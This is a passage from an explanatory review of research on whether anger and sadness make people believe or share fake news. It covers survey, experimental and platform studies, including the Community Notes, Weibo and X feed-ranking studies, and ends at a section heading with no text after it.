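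This explanation is plausible, since an instruction can't affect people who ignore it. But it means the effect depends on participants who read and follow instructions closely, and these people are also the most likely to give researchers the answers they seem to want.

In a master's thesis, *Investigating the relationship between reliance on emotion versus reason and fake news*, Okret (2020) tried a similar manipulation with headlines about COVID-19. He found no difference in belief in fake news between people assigned to rely on emotion and those assigned to rely on reason, but with only 170 participants, he could easily have missed a difference as small as the 0.09 points in the earlier experiments. He also found that people who were more concerned about the virus rated news as less accurate on average, which doesn't fit the idea that any strong feeling makes people more credulous. However,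 concern about a disease isn't quite the same as a mood, and worried people may have followed the news more closely.

### Using an emotion and having one

The instruction to rely on emotion didn't give participants any particular feeling, so even if it worked as intended, the experiments don't show what happens when people become angry or sad. One participant might have relied on annoyance at a headline, another on amusement, and a third on a vague hunch. Researchers sometimes confuse telling people to rely on emotion with making them feel a particular emotion. Phillips and colleagues, for example, cite the experiments as evidence about "inducing an emotional state".

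How strongly people feel an emotion can also differ from how much they rely on emotion to judge a story. Dana may be furious about her parking fine and still check the council's accounts before she believes the story about the taps, while her calm neighbour may believe it because it "sounds about right". Martel and colleagues assumed that people who feel more emotion also rely on it more, because they saw no other clear reason why mood should affect judgment. But neither of their studies tested this link. The first measured people's moods but didn't ask how they made their judgments, and the second manipulated how people made their judgments but didn't measure their moods.

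The Appraisal-Tendency Framework suggests another way for mood to affect judgment. An angry person may feel more certain and blame others more readily even while trying to be logical. Telling her to ignore her feelings might then help little, because she wouldn't recognize her certainty as a feeling. Experiments could compare the two explanations by inducing anger or sadness and then telling people to use either emotion or reason. The instruction should make a large difference in both moods if reliance matters, but if appraisals matter, angry and sad people should still differ when they are all trying to use reason.

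Martel and colleagues conclude that making people "less emotional consumers of news media" may reduce belief in fake news. Their reason group gives no direct support for this, because it reported using less emotion than the control group (2.06 compared with 2.50) but believed fake headlines just as much. The result doesn't refute the idea either, because if belief fell in proportion to reliance on emotion, the drop would be only about 0.05 points, too small for these experiments to detect reliably. Other researchers have since taught people to regulate their emotions and found little credible evidence that this reduces belief in fake news.

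Relying on emotion does not necessarily lead people to believe a story, either. Emotional wording made readers more suspicious in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues, and suspicion can itself be a gut feeling. A reader who goes by her feelings might reject the post about the gold taps at once because its capital letters annoy her. Martel and colleagues did not match their fake and true headlines for emotional content, and they acknowledge that doing so might change the result. Whether relying on emotion raises or lowers belief may therefore depend on whether the reader's feelings make the story seem true or suspect.

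## The view that anger often shows a falsehood has been recognised

In the accounts above, anger changes what a reader believes. Other researchers think that people often become angry at a false story because they can see it is false. If Dana has seen the ordinary steel taps in the mayor's bathroom, the post about gold ones may make her furious with whoever wrote it. A researcher who knew only that the false post had angered her might conclude that she believed it.

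Her anger could have several sources, with different implications for belief.

| Source of Dana's anger | Does she believe the post? | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Her parking fine | She has not read it yet | The anger |
| The mayor's spending | Yes | The belief |
| The person who made up the story | No | The disbelief |

Studies that only ask people how angry they are after reading cannot separate these cases.

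### Why spotting a lie might make someone angry

Lühring and colleagues connect the findings of their Austrian survey to a theory called open vigilance. People depend heavily on what others tell them, even though others may mislead them by accident or on purpose. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that communication remains worthwhile because people have mental mechanisms for checking messages. According to Lühring and colleagues, the theory holds that people are sceptical by default and accept new information only if it passes checks. They consider whether it fits what they already know, whether the source is trustworthy and whether the arguments are good. According to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), these mechanisms lead people to reject messages that clash with their existing beliefs.

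In *Emotional Vigilance*, Dezecache and Mercier (2024) extend the idea to displays of emotion, which they regard as signals that people can use strategically. If they are right, others have reason to check those signals too, which would help explain why readers distrust angry wording.

Lühring and colleagues also argue that evolution would not have favoured emotions that always made people easier to fool, because dishonest people would constantly exploit them. This is a reason to doubt that emotion makes people gullible in every situation. But we can infer little from it about how emotion affects belief in anonymous posts, which nobody had to judge while emotions were evolving.

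Open vigilance also explains only why people reject a false story, not why they get angry about it. The Appraisal-Tendency Framework, which predicts that angry people judge hastily, can also explain this anger, because a reader who is sure that someone made up a story has both the certainty and the blame that go with anger. The framework suggests that an innocent mistake, such as a wrong date, should annoy readers much less.

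### Anger at headlines from the other side

In *Emotion may predict susceptibility to fake news*, Bago, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2022) tested whether people judge headlines less accurately when the headlines provoke emotion. In the first of their four studies, 998 people from Mechanical Turk each saw 16 political headlines. Half were true and half fake, and each half contained equal numbers favouring Republicans and Democrats. Participants said whether each headline described something that really happened. They also picked any emojis that matched how it made them feel, from a set representing anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

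People reported an emotion for 69 per cent of headlines, and about as often for true headlines as for fake ones. When they reported one, the odds that they believed the headline (the chance of believing it divided by the chance of not believing it) were higher than when they reported none, by a factor of about 3.3 for true headlines and 4.2 for fake ones. For example, if someone had a 20 per cent chance of believing a particular fake headline when she reported no emotion, the chance would be about 51 per cent when she reported one. Because the increase was larger for fake headlines, reporting an emotion was associated with worse discernment (p = 0.02).

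Bago and colleagues warn that a ceiling effect could explain this, because people already believed many of the true headlines. That seems less of a problem here than in studies that subtract percentages, because their model compared odds. In a simple version of signal detection theory, becoming readier to believe all headlines multiplies the odds of believing true and fake ones by the same factor. But a few true headlines that some readers would never accept could still produce the result. Belief may also have caused the emotion.

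The separate emotions did not all follow the overall pattern:

- Anger went with better discernment, but only on discordant headlines.
- Disgust went with worse discernment, as did happiness on discordant headlines.
- Sadness, fear and surprise leaned towards worse discernment, but none of these links was statistically significant.

The result for anger is what one would expect if readers were angry at falsehoods about their own side. It also counts against the simpler explanation that angry partisans dismiss anything unwelcome, since they would then reject true discordant headlines along with fake ones, and their discernment would not improve. Some readers may instead have been angry at true discordant headlines because they believed them, which would also link anger to better discernment. In both cases, readers' judgment of the headline would have caused their anger.

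Bago and colleagues note that these results conflict with the prediction that anger makes people judge carelessly while fear and sadness make them think. Sadness was associated with more belief overall, but its link with discernment was too weak to count as evidence that sadness harms judgment. However, the results conflict with the Appraisal-Tendency Framework only as researchers apply it to emotions a story provokes, because this analysis did not include participants' moods before reading.

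Half of the participants reported their emotions before judging accuracy, and half did so afterwards. Those who reported emotions first did so for 73 per cent of headlines, compared with 66 per cent for the other group, which suggests that such feelings fade quickly. The order did not significantly change the overall relationship between emotion and belief. This makes it less likely that asking about accuracy created the relationship, but people can decide that a headline is false before anyone asks them.

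### The Austrian attempt to reproduce the mood finding

Lühring and colleagues tested whether people in a more emotional mood are worse at telling true news from false, as Martel and colleagues had found. Before seeing the data, they registered their predictions that people with stronger positive or negative moods would do worse, and specifically people who were more aroused, angrier or more anxious.

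None of these predictions held. Of the 20 mood words that both studies used, none was associated with significantly worse discernment between true and false items. People who had felt more afraid or jittery believed false items somewhat more, while those who had felt more inspired showed better discernment.

People rated the accuracy of true and false items on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows how the difference between their ratings of true and false items changed with each point on a mood measure. Mood was measured before they saw any news.

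| Prior mood | Change in discernment | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −1.11 | 0.334 |
| Anxiety | −1.88 | 0.101 |
| Arousal | −0.05 | 0.174 |

The arousal score is on a different scale from the other two, so their sizes can't be compared. Sadness, for which the researchers had made no specific prediction, was not significantly linked to discernment either (−0.52). More anxious people rated false items as slightly more accurate (p = 0.023), but this result was no longer significant after the planned correction for testing several hypotheses.

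The Austrian survey's null result could have missed a small effect of anger, but probably not one as large as the American figure suggests. The survey's published figures for anger imply a margin of error of roughly 2.3 points either way, so they are hard to reconcile with a fall in discernment of more than about 3.4 points. Martel and colleagues' American result for feeling hostile corresponds to a fall of about 5 points on the same scale.

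The two surveys also asked about different periods, the past few days in Austria and the present moment in the United States. Lühring and colleagues noticed this only after collecting the data. They argue that people probably drew on their current mood anyway, and that if the time period does explain the difference, emotions closer to the moment of reading must matter more. The second argument supports the importance of immediate reactions, but it also means that current mood might affect discernment, as Martel and colleagues claimed. Asking participants to name their emotions after every item may also have weakened any effect of mood.

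Careless answers may also explain the difference, since they could have produced much of the American pattern. Lühring and colleagues excluded 24 people who finished in under 20 minutes, when the median was 47, and looked for people who gave the same answer repeatedly. If careless answers caused the earlier finding, it should disappear in a survey with these checks.

### What the Austrian readers felt and wrote

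The researchers learned little from participants' mood beforehand and more from their reactions to the items. Participants were 0.67 points angrier on a six-point scale after false items than after true ones. They also felt less joy after false items, but sadness and anxiety did not differ clearly between the two.

Participants' first written thoughts, 5,613 in all, suggest why false items made them angrier. Angry words made up 3.7 per cent of what they wrote about false items and 1.1 per cent of what they wrote about true ones. The words that most distinguished responses to false items included the German for "bullshit", "nonsense", "fake", "disbelief" and "shaking my head". For most of these people, the anger evidently did not come from believing the story.

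These comments are useful because participants wrote them before anyone asked about accuracy or named an emotion for them. But they do not show whether anger or disbelief came first, because someone who writes "bullshit" expresses both at once.

People who were especially good or especially bad at recognising false items felt more anger at them than people in between. Lühring and colleagues think that most people were angry about the falsehood itself, while some were angry about what the item claimed.

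A curve like this could explain why studies that fit a straight line disagree. For example, suppose equal numbers of readers reject a story, are unsure about it and believe it. If the average anger in these groups is 3, 1 and 3, the correlation between anger and belief is zero, although anger is closely related to how sure people are. The correlation would be positive if the sample had more readers who believe the story, and negative if it had more who reject it.

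The evidence for the curve is modest. The curve explained only about 2 per cent more of the variation in anger than a straight line did. Few participants believed the false items, so the rise in anger among those who did rests on little data. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute involved in the survey, omits this rise from its summary, *Do Emotions Make Us More Susceptible to Misinformation?* (2025), which reports only that people who felt angry at false news were more likely to identify it correctly.

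Unlike anger, anxiety and sadness both went with higher accuracy ratings for false items (b = 0.21 for anxiety and 0.11 for sadness). But sadness went with higher ratings for true items almost as much (b = 0.08), so it was only weakly related to how well people told true items from false ones.

Belief could also be producing these links. Many of the false items described alleged side effects of vaccines and other preventive measures. Such reports could worry or sadden people who believed them and annoy people who did not. The contrast between anger and sadness could therefore appear even if neither emotion affected anyone's thinking.

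Another part of the survey gives the strongest sign that belief came first. Before seeing the news, participants rated nine statements about COVID-19, such as "Masks threaten the health of children", and eight of the nine were false. The next table shows how people who agreed more with common misconceptions reacted to the news, compared with people who agreed less.

| Emotion | After false items | After true items |
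|---|---|---|
| Anger | Slightly less | More |
| Anxiety | More | No clear difference |
| Sadness | More | No clear difference |

People had already reported their beliefs before the items angered them, so that anger cannot have caused those beliefs. The results also show that the name of this view is slightly too generous to readers. Anger seems to indicate that an item conflicts with what the reader already believes, which means the reader has recognised a falsehood only if that belief is correct. Someone convinced that vaccines are dangerous can be just as angry at an accurate report that they are safe.

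### How far the Austrian sample carries

Of the 422 participants, 259 placed themselves left of centre and 36 right of centre, and only 4.5 per cent did not intend to get vaccinated. The false items mostly attacked vaccines and other health measures, which the Austrian far right generally opposed at the time. The false items were therefore unwelcome to most participants as well as false. In a sample with more opponents of vaccination, true items might have provoked more of the anger.

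Bago and colleagues likewise found that anger was linked to better discernment only for headlines that conflicted with the reader's politics. Neither study shows that anger helps people notice falsehoods that suit them, which is where they most need help. If Dana's neighbour dislikes the mayor, he may enjoy being angry about the gold taps and not wonder whether they exist.

Lühring and colleagues suggest that anger may help people recognise implausible claims, but their results would look the same if people recognised them first and the anger had no effect. Reactions were also mild, with anger averaging less than one point, and people who come across false claims while arguing online may feel and behave differently.

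### Readers who seldom spot the falsehood

If anger comes from recognising falsehoods, it should predict discernment poorly among people who rarely recognise them. *Happiness and surprise are associated with worse truth discernment of COVID-19 headlines* (Rosenzweig, Bago and colleagues, 2021) used much the same method with 1,341 Facebook users in Nigeria. Seventy per cent of them believed most of the false headlines they saw. Anger was associated with less belief in headlines, whether true or false, and its link with discernment was positive but not statistically significant. This fits the idea that anger marks disbelief, but that disbelief can extend to true headlines.

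The Finnish face-tracking study *Sad but true* (Halko, Halonen and colleagues, 2026) is harder to reconcile with this view. It tested 62 people with political statements, half of them false, and linked angry and sad expressions with higher trust in the statements. The link was about equally strong for true and false statements. It was also small, as a typical increase in either expression accompanied a rise in trust of one to one and a half points on a 100-point scale.

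These participants were unlikely to be angry at a lie they had caught, because they judged only about 17 of 32 statements correctly, barely better than guessing. The researchers had made each false statement by subtly altering details of a true one. A furrowed brow may also have come from concentration rather than anger. Even so, the study gives reason not to treat an angry reaction as a general sign of disbelief. When a falsehood is plausible, people may more often be angry about what it describes than about the lie itself.

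### What happens when a fact-check appears

Community Notes on X provide evidence about whether anger comes before or after people recognise a falsehood. A note appears under the post it corrects once enough users with access to the programme have rated it as helpful, so only people who reply after that point see the note. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2024) used this change in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* to study how learning that a post is misleading affects people's replies.

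The dataset contained 2,225,260 direct replies to 1,841 misleading posts. The main analysis compared replies from the 16 hours before a note appeared on a post with replies from the 16 hours after, and covered posts with at least five replies both before and after the note. A program estimated the probability that each reply expressed a given emotion.

| Emotion in replies | Before the note | After the note | Change |
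|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.154 | 0.174 | +13.2% |
| Disgust | 0.090 | 0.094 | +4.7% |
| Moral outrage | 0.019 | 0.023 | +16.0% |
| Surprise | 0.184 | 0.174 | −5.7% |

Sadness, fear and joy did not change significantly. Anger rose in replies to both political and non-political posts, so party loyalty probably does not fully explain the increase. In absolute terms the changes were small, about two percentage points for anger.

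The rise in moral outrage is weaker evidence of a distinct emotion than it seems. Chuai and colleagues measured outrage by multiplying the anger score by the disgust score, and they treat its larger rise as a sign of an emotion beyond those two. But if anger rises by 13.2 per cent and disgust by 4.7 per cent in the same replies, their product rises by about 18.5 per cent anyway. A separate program trained to recognise outrage also found an increase, which is better evidence.

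Chuai and colleagues offer several reasons to doubt that the anger came from supporters of the post's author who were angry at the correction. Only 0.6 per cent of later replies mentioned the notes, and those replies contained less outrage than the rest. Two of the researchers also read the most outraged reply that followed the note on each of 100 randomly chosen posts, and all 100 replies were aimed at the post or its author. This evidence is not conclusive, because an angry reply about a post's content could come from somebody who believes the post, and the most outraged replies may not be typical.

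The design is stronger than a survey that measures anger and belief together, because the information that a post was misleading came before the anger. Anger had been stable in the hours before the notes appeared, and the results were similar when the researchers looked at only two hours on either side. But the study was not a randomised experiment. Notes appear when enough people have rated them as helpful, which may be when a post is attracting attention from its critics. The people replying may also have changed, since a note might draw in hostile readers and discourage friendly ones without changing anyone's feelings.

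The notes also told readers that the posts were misleading. This supports the claim that people can express anger because they believe they have seen a falsehood, but it does not show how often readers reach that conclusion on their own. No one measured what the people replying believed.

### What recognition cannot explain

This view would explain why false items can provoke anger without convincing people, and why anger at an item relates differently to belief than a bad mood before seeing it. It also fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that people who were angrier at a false post were more willing to correct it.

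This view cannot explain experiments in which the anger came first. Greenstein and Franklin's students accepted more false details about a film after an experimenter had angered them with an insult. Weeks's participants wrote about what angered them in politics before they saw any false claims. Neither group had a falsehood to recognise when the anger began. Prior anger had no effect in Austria, but that does not refute these results. Everyday anger over several days may be weaker than anger an experimenter has just provoked, and Weeks found that the effect depended on party.

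Public advice often fails to distinguish between the two kinds of anger. ScienceUpFirst's *What makes you see red?* warns about websites and posts that set off strong emotions, then supports the warning with the experiment in which researchers insulted people. A reader who follows such advice might start to distrust her irritation even when it is a sign that a story is nonsense.

Both kinds of anger could operate in the same person. Dana may correctly reject the post about the taps, become angry at its author, and read the next post in her feed while still angry. According to the Appraisal-Tendency Framework, she should judge that next post more hastily. Researchers could look for this effect in existing data, because Bago and colleagues and Lühring and colleagues both showed their items in random order. If anger carries over, people should be worse at judging items that follow an infuriating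 one.

Recognising that a story is false also doesn't explain why anger might make people want to share it. In an experiment on climate news with 184 participants, *When Good People Make Fake News Go Viral* found that fake news provoked more anger than real news, as this view predicts, but that this anger was also related to people's intention to share. Some participants may have wanted to mock the story or warn others about it, while others may have believed it or not cared whether it was true.

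## The view that anger drives sharing whatever people believe

People can share a post without believing it. Dana might pass on the story about the gold taps to condemn whoever made it up or to warn her friends. Her neighbour, who supports the opposition, might share it to show which side he is on, without caring much whether the taps exist. If anger gives people reasons like these to share, it can help misleading news spread without making anyone more gullible.

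McLoughlin, Brady and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online*, argue that moral outrage drives people to share news whether or not they believe it. Expressing outrage can show loyalty to a political group or announce a moral position, even if the story is false. They also cite research suggesting that people who express outrage seem more trustworthy, and that outraged posts get more likes and shares, which encourages people to write more of them.

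McLoughlin and colleagues also consider why people might check outraged posts with extra care. Sharing a falsehood can damage a person's reputation, and outraged posts tend to reach an unusually large audience. But the researchers speculate, without having tested it, that people caught sharing a false story can say they only meant it was "outrageous if true".

### Outrage at reliable and unreliable sites

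The researchers ran eight observational studies in four pairs, each covering Facebook and Twitter over the same months. The studies used 1,063,298 Facebook links and 44,529 tweets from 2017 and from August 2020 to February 2021. Every link led to a news site, and the researchers classed the link as misinformation or trustworthy based on professional organisations' ratings of the site.

The first two pairs used articles or sites posted by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that tried to sow discord in American politics. The agency presumably meant to provoke people with everything it posted, so comparing its reliable and unreliable links is a fairly strict test. The third pair compared reliable and unreliable links posted by the same users, because the two kinds of news usually reach different audiences. The fourth placed sites on a continuous scale of quality.

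On Facebook, the researchers counted "Angry" reactions, which may indicate anger without the disgust that is also part of outrage. On Twitter, they analysed replies with a program trained to recognise moral outrage.

Unreliable sites provoked more outrage in all eight studies. In the three Twitter studies that divided sites into two classes, the odds that replies contained outrage were 2.66, 1.87 and 1.57 times as high for unreliable sites as for reliable ones. Among these three studies, and among the Facebook studies, the difference was smallest when the same users had posted both kinds of links, so part of it may come from who posts and reads unreliable news.

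Unreliable sites were more strongly linked to "Angry" reactions than to "Sad", "Love" or "Wow" reactions. In the fourth Twitter study, lower-quality sites drew more outrage but not clearly more negative language in general.

### Outrage and the number of shares

McLoughlin and colleagues then tested whether links that provoked more outrage were shared more. The Facebook figures below are regression coefficients, where 0 means no relationship. The Twitter figures are ratios, where 1 means no relationship.

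| Data | Reliable sites | Unreliable sites |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Facebook, 2020–21, sites the Russian agency had used | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Facebook, 2020–21, links from the same users | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Twitter, 2017 | 2.42 | 3.31 |
| Twitter, 2020–21, sites the Russian agency had used | 5.39 | 9.05 |
| Twitter, 2020–21, links from the same users | 10.15 | 6.89 |

Outrage was associated with more shares for both reliable and unreliable sites. It is less clear whether the association was stronger for unreliable sites. The differences on Facebook are small, and they couldn't be tested directly because Facebook adds random noise to these data to protect privacy. On Twitter, the difference reversed in the study of links from the same users.

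Popularity alone could produce much of this pattern. Suppose that 2 per cent of the people who see any post share it, and a different 1 per cent reply angrily. A post with 100 readers will get two shares and one angry reply, while a post with 10,000 readers will get 200 shares and 100 angry replies. The number of angry replies would then predict the number of shares perfectly, even though no angry reader shared anything. On Facebook, the relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for audience size, which addresses this problem. But a gripping story may provoke both more shares and more anger from an audience of the same size. Wide sharing can also cause anger by bringing a post to people who oppose it.

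### Links classed by their source

The researchers classified whole sites, which let them study a million links, but they did not check whether each article was false. Kellogg Insight's *Feeling Outraged?* (2024) reports that the sites classed as misinformation were six times as likely as reliable sites to produce content that fact-checkers had found false or misleading. That supports the classification but doesn't show how many of the links were false. For example, if 2 per cent of the stories on reliable sites and 12 per cent of those on unreliable sites were false, the ratio would be six, but most links of both kinds would be accurate. The results may therefore partly describe slanted or sensational reporting of real events.

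McLoughlin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may also have clicked "Angry" because they recognised an article as false. This would be consistent with the view that anger spreads posts that people don't believe, but it would mean that shares don't necessarily show support, since some people may share a story to call it a lie.

Newer data may be hard to get. In *Researchers Consider the Relationship Between Misinformation, Outrage, and the Sharing of Content* (Iyer, 2024), Molly Crockett, one of the paper's authors, says that the team applied for the Facebook data in August 2018 and spent 2019 waiting for them. She says that Twitter has since cut off researchers' access.

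### Sharing and accuracy in the experiments

The two experiments used individual headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had assessed, which avoids the problem of classifying whole sites. Each participant saw 20 headlines, some true and some false. The researchers had chosen them through earlier testing so that half provoked a lot of outrage and half provoked little. In one experiment, 730 Americans said how likely they would be to share each headline, and in the other, 745 said how accurate each one seemed.

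People were more willing to share headlines that provoked more outrage (b = 0.25, p = 0.003), and the effect was almost identical for true and false headlines. (The manuscript gives a p-value of 0.09 for the difference, but the confidence interval, from −0.31 to 0.31, implies about 0.99.) Outrage had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were, which makes these results the best evidence that anger drives sharing whatever people believe.

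But the outrageous headlines also reported different events from the other headlines. A corruption scandal may be more worth sharing than a minor announcement, even to someone who isn't angry about it. To isolate the effect of outrage, researchers would have to vary how much of it the same story provokes.

The accuracy result is also imprecise. Participants rated true headlines as more accurate than false ones (b = 0.65), and the estimated effect of outrage on that gap was 0.15 (confidence interval −0.38 to 0.68). Outrage could have removed more than half of the gap or roughly doubled it. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, says that misinformation exploits outrage "at the cost of accuracy". These experiments did not show that outrage made people worse at telling true headlines from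 false ones, but they did not rule it out.

Participants in the experiments were about as willing to share false headlines as true ones, whether the headlines provoked much outrage or little. They seem to have paid little attention to accuracy when deciding what to share, but outrage does not appear to be the reason. These results don't support the contrast that William Brady, who co-wrote the paper, drew when he spoke to Kellogg Insight. He said people are fairly good at recognising misinformation, but this ability "goes out the window" when an article provokes outrage.

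### Sharing links without opening them

McLoughlin and colleagues also counted how often Facebook users shared a link without opening it. They reasoned that people who want to share accurate information should read an article first, so sharing it unread suggests other motives, such as loyalty or habit. Links with more "Angry" reactions got more unread shares. In the three datasets, the coefficients were 0.63, 0.33 and 0.31 for unreliable sites and 0.50, 0.31 and 0.30 for reliable ones, so the two kinds of site differed very little in the later two.

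However, a link that gets more shares overall will also get more unread shares, so the proportion of shares that were unread would be a better measure of careless sharing. The coefficients for unread shares are lower than those for all shares, though the two may not be on the same scale.

The results were also similar for every emotional reaction, including "Sad". McLoughlin and colleagues conclude that emotions in general, not only outrage, affect motives unrelated to accuracy. This weakens the case that anger has a special role, since loyalty and condemnation would not obviously lead people to share a sad story without reading it.

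### Angry words on Weibo and Twitter

Among 32,479 news posts on the Chinese platform Weibo, the false ones contained more anger and less joy than the true ones, and angrier posts got more retweets. Shifting a tenth of a post's emotional content from joy to anger was associated with about 5.8 more retweets in the first two days. Most of that increase came from the loss of joy, because shifting a tenth from other negative emotions to anger was associated with only about 2.2 more. The comparison of true and false posts is also biased, because the false posts had all spread widely before an official Weibo committee ruled on them, while the true ones came from credible verified accounts.

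A related questionnaire, with 1,291 responses from Weibo users, is one of the few direct tests of why people share angry news. People reported stronger motives to manage anxiety and pass on information for sharing angry posts than for sharing joyful ones. Their motive to manage relationships was no stronger, and their motive to enhance their own image was weaker. These answers fit the idea that angry people share to warn others better than the idea that they share to show loyalty. However, the questionnaire used only 15 posts, and people may not admit, or know, that they share things to impress their friends.

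Pröllochs, Bär and Feuerriegel (2021), in *Emotions in online rumor diffusion*, analysed 107,014 Twitter cascades, which are chains of retweets that each start from one post. They measured emotion by counting emotion words in the replies, and scored anger against fear and joy against sadness as pairs of opposites. Cascades with more anger relative to fear were larger and lasted longer. Cascades were about 19 per cent larger for each one-standard-deviation increase in "aggressiveness", a combination of anger and anticipation.

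In *Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* (2021), the same researchers found that anger was associated with a larger increase in spread for false rumours than for true ones. Both papers appear to have analysed the same tweets, since the true and false cascades in the second paper add up to 107,014, the same total as in the first, so the second finding should not be counted as independent confirmation.

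Replies to the true rumours contained a higher proportion of angry words than replies to the false ones. This result conflicts with the finding that unreliable sites provoke more outrage, although the two papers measured falsehood and anger differently. False rumours also spread more widely when their replies were more positive overall, which is hard to explain by outrage alone.

The word counts are a crude measure of emotion. In the first paper, they had a correlation of only 0.17 with people's own ratings of the rumours. The word list counts "strike" in a report of an air strike as anger, and "food" in the name of a television channel as joy. Pröllochs and colleagues argue that the emotional wording comes before the cascade, which would make it a more plausible cause. But people can write replies while a cascade is growing, so the spread may have produced some of the anger.

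### Deciding what to do with a known falsehood

Horner, Galletta and colleagues (2021), in *Emotions*, came closer to testing whether people share things they know to be false. Around the time of the 2020 US election, they showed each of 879 Americans one of eight false political headlines. One claimed that the Trump campaign, or in another version the Biden campaign, had hired hackers to plant viruses in voting machines. According to Dupont, in *Emotions fuel the spread of fake news, BGSU researcher finds*, participants reported their feelings and how likely they thought the headline was to be true. They then learned that it was false and said what they would do with it.

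Some said the story was close enough to the truth and they would still share it. So people may share a story after learning that its literal claim is false, while still believing something broader, such as that the other party cheats.

The participants fell into three groups.

| Group | Feelings about the headline | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| "Hot" | Strong positive and negative emotions | More likely to spread it or to counter it |
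| "Upset" | Mostly negative emotions | Counter it, and seldom spread it |
| "Cold" (the largest group) | Little emotion | Usually neither |

The upset group wanted to push back, for example by posting a link to a fact-check, rather than share the stories. This counts against the view that anger makes people spread stories whatever they believe. Dennis Galletta, one of the researchers, concludes in the University of Pittsburgh's *How emotions fuel fake news on social media* that "we can't just say anger drives it all".

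Partisanship may explain part of this. People felt more negative about headlines that attacked their own side and were more inclined to counter them. Some members of the cold group said it was not their place to get involved, or that they did not want friction with family and friends. Anger may need to be strong enough to overcome that reluctance before it affects what people share.

### What happens with sadness

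The evidence about sadness is thinner, and much of it does not measure sadness separately.

| Evidence | Result for sadness |
|---|---|
| Facebook links (McLoughlin and colleagues) | "Sad" reactions had a weaker link with unreliable sites than "Angry" ones, but also went with more unread shares |
| Weibo posts | Very sad posts were rarer among false news, with no separate estimate of how sadness affected retweets |
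| Twitter cascades (Pröllochs and colleagues) | No clear difference between joy and sadness in how far rumours spread |
| False headlines (Horner and colleagues) | The three groups combine sadness with other emotions |

The result for joy and sadness does not show that sadness has no effect. If both emotions increased sharing by the same amount, the difference between them would be zero.

Sad stories can also spread. In Facebook data on 16,852 political articles from Mexico's 2018 election campaign, a thousand more "Sad" reactions went with 146 per cent more shares, compared with 22 per cent for a thousand more "Angry" reactions. But "Angry" reactions were about 17 times as common. An increase of two standard deviations, which is large relative to how much each reaction varied across articles, went with 10 per cent more shares for "Sad" and 21 per cent more for "Angry".

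Many of the articles with the most "Sad" reactions described tragedies, such as the murder of local candidates. Sharing such a story may be much less likely to start an argument with friends than sharing an angry political story. These articles came from mainstream news sites, so they don't show whether sadness helps false stories spread, but they are evidence against the assumption that sadness generally stops people from sharing political news.

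### How feed ranking can add to the effect

A post can also spread because a platform shows it to more people. In 2023, Twitter's ranking program chose posts partly by predicting whether a user would retweet them, reply to them or spend at least two minutes on them. If Dana replies to the post about the taps with "This is a lie", her reply counts as engagement, and the platform may show the post to more people. Brady makes the same point in Kellogg Insight. Angry replies may also make the people who see them angrier. In the climate experiment described in *When Good People Make Fake News Go Viral*, fake news provoked more anger when uncivil comments followed it.

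An invented example shows how small effects can combine. Suppose that each share of a post reaches 40 new people and 2 per cent of them share it. Each share then leads to 0.8 more on average, and the expected size of the whole cascade, including the original post, is:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5

If anger raises the sharing rate from 2 to 2.2 per cent, each share leads to 0.88 more on average, and the expected size of the cascade rises from 5 shares to about 8. If the platform also shows each share to 44 people instead of 40, each share leads to 0.968 more, and the expected size rises to about 31. Together, the two 10 per cent increases make the expected cascade about six times as large. Real cascades grow less than this because they run out of new people to reach.

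Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether Twitter's ranking favoured emotional posts. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking program had selected for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated the emotions in each tweet without knowing which list it came from. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher the ratings were for the program's selections.

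| Emotion | In the tweet | In the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Anxiety | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | 0.22 | 0.09 |

For political tweets, the figures for anger rose to 0.75 and 0.37. Users did not seem to want this anger, because they were less interested in seeing more of the political tweets chosen by the program than of those from the chronological list (−0.18). Milli and colleagues had expected the program's choices to make readers happier and less angry, because they assumed that pleasant feelings bring people back. Readers felt slightly happier but also angrier. The study did not measure whether the tweets were accurate.

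*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments that changed what people saw on X. *Science* published the study in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, a browser extension reordered the feeds of some of the 1,256 participants. In one experiment, it moved posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms down the feed. In the other, it added more of these posts. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed. Short surveys in the feed asked people to rate how they felt from 0 to 100.

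| Outcome, compared with control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |
| Reshare rate | 0.46% (control 0.74%) | 1.07% (control 0.52%) |

Hostile posts affected anger and sadness by similar amounts. In the survey after the experiment, neither emotion differed significantly from its level in the control group, which suggests that the effects did not last.

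Reshare rates differed in the direction this view predicts, but neither difference was statistically significant. Piccardi and colleagues think any effect on engagement would be small. Yet the reshare rate among people who saw more hostile posts was twice that of their control group, so the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect an effect. The researchers also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones, which is surprising if outrage makes people share. They did not record whether the shared posts were true.

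## Whether anger shortens deliberation before sharing

Anger could make people share more in two ways. It could cut their thinking short, so that Dana shares the post about the gold taps before she notices that the photograph looks fake. Or it could give her a reason to share, such as shaming the mayor, even if she thinks for as long as usual. Response times can help distinguish these explanations, although an angry person may also decide quickly because she badly wants to share.

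### A model of how people decide

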